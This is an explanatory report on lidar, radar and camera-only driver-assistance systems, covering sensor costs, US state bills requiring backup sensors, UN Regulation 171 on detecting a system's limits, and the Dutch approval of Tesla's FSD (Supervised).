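The term "vision-only" can be misleading. DSF.my's *XPENG P7+ Has LiDAR-less AI Hawk Autonomous System* uses it for the P7+, which has radars and ultrasonic sensors as well as 11 cameras. The table compares the P7+ with the other cars.

| Car | Lidar | Radar | Cameras | Ultrasonic sensors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivian R2, planned for late 2026 | One | Several | 65 megapixels in total | Yes |
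| Volvo EX90, 2026 model year | None | Five | Eight outside, two inside | 16 |
| Xpeng P7+ | None | Several | 11 | Yes |
| Tesla Model Y, 2023 (US) | None | None | Eight | None |

Thick fog, one of the conditions NHTSA is investigating, can cut lidar's range to a few tens of metres but hardly weakens radar. A Volvo without lidar may therefore still use its radar to detect a vehicle that its cameras miss. Whether it does depends on how the software uses the radar, which a list of sensors can't show.

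Xpeng and Volvo are only partial precedents for Tesla. Their decisions to drop lidar support the view that a supervised car can do without it, but both companies still use radar. Neither has endorsed Musk's claim that radar makes a car less safe.

### How much of the cost argument remains

Volvo cut the price of its 2026 cars by €1,500 when it removed lidar, according to 32cars.ru's *Volvo ES90 and EX90 will ship without lidar in 2026*. This retail figure may be well above or below what Volvo paid Luminar. The payment to Norwegian owners is similar in size, but it compensates them for lost features as well as an unused sensor.

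An extra $1,500 would be about 3 percent of the price of an R2. For a company that makes a million cars a year, it would total $1.5 billion annually, and even a $200 sensor would cost $200 million. A small cost per car can therefore be a good reason to leave out a sensor that adds little.

Whether lidar is worth the money depends mostly on how many crashes it prevents. Tesla's own figure for FSD is one major collision every 5.3 million miles. At that rate, about 2.8 percent of cars driven 150,000 miles over their lives would have a major collision. If lidar prevented a fifth of these, as in Volvo's most optimistic forecast, it would prevent one collision for every 177 cars. Each collision prevented would cost about $265,000 if lidar cost $1,500 per car, $88,000 at $500 and $35,000 at $200.

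At the lower prices, lidar would look like a reasonable safety purchase. But if it prevented only 2 percent of major collisions, each of these costs would be ten times higher. Lidar also needs computing power and software, as Volvo discovered, and a cheaper sensor doesn't by itself reduce those costs.

The cost argument against radar is weaker. Xpeng kept radar in a car designed to be cheap to build, and Volvo kept five radars while removing a more expensive sensor. If radar cost too much for an ordinary car, both companies would have had good reason to drop it as well. Leaving out radar probably saves Tesla more in engineering effort than in parts.

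### State bills that would require backup sensors

No US federal rule prescribes which sensors a car must use to drive itself. Two state bills would set such a rule for driverless cars. The New Jersey Legislature's *An Act establishing a fully autonomous vehicle pilot program* (2026) would require a camera system and "two distinct sensing modalities". If the cameras failed, the other two would have to detect and track obstacles well enough for the car to avoid them while it came to a safe stop. The bill names neither lidar nor radar, but in practice it would require both, according to The Next Web's *New Jersey could ban Tesla’s Robotaxi with one line about sensors*.

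The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the vehicle and traffic law* (2026) would permit driverless cars in Albany and Rensselaer counties until July 2028. Its definition of a "fully autonomous vehicle" requires backup sensors, so a camera-only car would not qualify.

The best argument for these bills is that a driverless car must be able to pull over safely even when fog or dust has impaired every camera. Andrew Zwicker, the physicist who sponsored the New Jersey bill, denied that it was "anti-Tesla". Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon safety researcher, told The Verge that a car needs lidar to drive at all hours on most public roads in New Jersey.

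Tesla has lobbied against the bill and emailed its New Jersey customers asking them to oppose it. A reasonable objection to specifying hardware is that a car could carry three kinds of sensor and still use them badly. In thick fog, a car with lidar and radar might also depend almost entirely on the radar beyond about 40 metres. A state could instead cover a car's cameras on a test track and require the car to stop safely by whatever means its makers chose. Such a test would be harder to administer, but it would measure the ability the bills are meant to guarantee.

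The New Jersey bill would also direct the state's transportation commissioner to write guidelines that keep driverless cars off the road in extreme weather. Ordinary morning fog or low sun might not count as extreme.

An Assembly committee approved its own version of the New Jersey bill on June 1, 2026, and sent it to the appropriations committee, according to LegiScan's *NJ S1677* (2026). Both states' bills were still pending in July. Neither would require new sensors in the 3.2 million cars that NHTSA is investigating, because FSD is a Level 2 system.

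### The UN rule on detecting a system's limits

*UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024) contains the closest match to NHTSA's concern. Many countries, including those in the European Union, use it to approve Level 2 systems before sale, but the United States doesn't apply it. The regulation doesn't require a particular sensor technology, so a camera-only car can comply. But the manufacturer must tell the approval authority what the system can detect and what its limits are, and the regulation lists fog, mist and light conditions among the possible limits.

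The wording of each requirement indicates how strict it is. A system must always do what it "shall" do, while "shall aim to" allows for circumstances in which it can't. The main provisions on poor visibility are:

- The system "shall aim to" detect when it has reached one of its limits.
- Once it detects this, it must stop assisting in a controllable way and notify the driver immediately.
- If it recognises that the car is approaching a limit, it must tell the driver "with appropriate lead time".
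- The manufacturer must document any limit the system can't detect, and convince the authority that this doesn't make it unsafe.
- The system "shall be capable of" detecting failures such as a blocked sensor.

Sun glare could fall under either the first or the last of these, and the regulation doesn't specify which. If an authority treats glare as a lighting condition, the system only has to aim to detect it. If the authority treats a camera blinded by the sun as a blocked sensor, the stricter requirement applies.

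It also doesn't give the lead time in seconds, though it requires designers to allow for the driver's reaction time. In the Rimrock example, the warning would have to come at least 4.6 seconds before the car reaches the obstacle.

Manufacturers must also declare the highest speed at which the system can avoid a stationary vehicle on a highway while braking at no more than 5 metres per second squared. The declared speed implies a minimum detection distance. A car travelling at 130 km/h needs 130 metres to stop at that rate, and if the software takes half a second to react, the system has to detect the stationary vehicle about 148 metres away. A camera can't be expected to do that in fog with 100-metre visibility, so a system that kept driving at 130 km/h in such fog would no longer have the ability its maker had declared.

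However, the authority runs its physical tests in conditions that allow the system to operate. For conditions it doesn't test, it can rely on the manufacturer's documentation. A system could therefore gain approval without a track test in fog, and much of the evidence about its limits would stay confidential.

### The Dutch approval of FSD

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved FSD (Supervised) on April 10, 2026, after testing it for more than 18 months. This was the first approval in Europe. RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 test runs and over 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres of driving in Europe.

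RDW's published explanations mention no minimum visibility and no ban on using FSD in fog or low sun. An RDW official told Reuters that drivers could use FSD in all road conditions (Alvarez, 2026, *Dutch regulator RDW notifies EU of plan to approve Tesla FSD (Supervised)*). The examples were narrow streets and paths shared with cyclists, so the remark was probably more about types of road than weather. Any visibility limits that Tesla declared may be in the confidential part of the file.

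In June, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a road-safety group, raised the American investigation in its *Letter to Minister on FSD Supervised* (2026). ETSC asked whether European regulators had examined the system's failure to warn drivers about degraded cameras and resolved it in the European version. RDW's explanation later that month doesn't mention the issue.

RDW says the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable, so the nine American crashes don't prove that the European software has the same fault, and the Dutch approval doesn't show that the cars NHTSA is investigating are safe. The European approval also covers only Tesla's newer hardware.

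RDW reported that nearly 40,000 Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres on Dutch roads after the approval "without any relevant incidents". At Tesla's own North American rate of one major collision per 5.3 million miles, the cars would have had about three over that distance on average, with about a 6 percent chance of having none. The result is encouraging, although RDW doesn't define a relevant incident, but it is very weak evidence about safety in fog. If thick fog made up 0.01 percent of the driving, the estimate for North America that Bijelic and colleagues cite, the cars would have covered only 2,400 kilometres in it, and the approval's first months were in spring and early summer. RDW has required Tesla to report monthly instead of annually, as is usual, and the reports covering winter should be more informative.

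The approval also departs from Regulation 171. RDW used Article 39 of the EU's vehicle-approval law, which exempts new technology from existing rules if it is at least as safe. According to Traficom (2026), the Finnish transport agency, the main departures are hands-free driving on ordinary roads, the way FSD chooses its speed, and exceptions to some provisions that don't fit an end-to-end network. None of these is explicitly about visibility, so Tesla presumably still has to meet the requirement to detect the system's limits.

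Hands-free driving could make a late warning more dangerous. Traficom points out that a driver who takes over has to move their hands to a steering wheel that may already be turning. If this adds half a second, a car at 100 km/h travels another 14 metres before the driver has control. Traficom viewed FSD positively overall and accepted that it had coped with difficult weather elsewhere. The agency's main worry about Finnish weather was slippery roads.

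Tesla has since made changes to satisfy regulators. It renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving and now requires hands on the wheel above 130 km/h, according to Jakobi in *Tesla Assisted Driving*. The system also issues attention warnings earlier, and drivers can now set it to exceed the speed limit by at most 10 percent, down from 50 percent. Jakobi doesn't mention any change to the camera-visibility alerts.

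EU countries may vote on the system on December 15, 2026, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026). Approval needs the support of at least 15 countries that together have 65 percent of the EU's population. Twelve had recognised the Dutch approval by early December, but Germany, the most populous, had not. If the proposal fails, the existing national approvals expire after six months.

If it passes, the European Commission must bring Regulation 171 into line with the new technology, as ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* explains. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which other manufacturers could use the same approach. The Commission could use the revision to require a minimum warning time, or a test in real fog and glare, for every maker's system.
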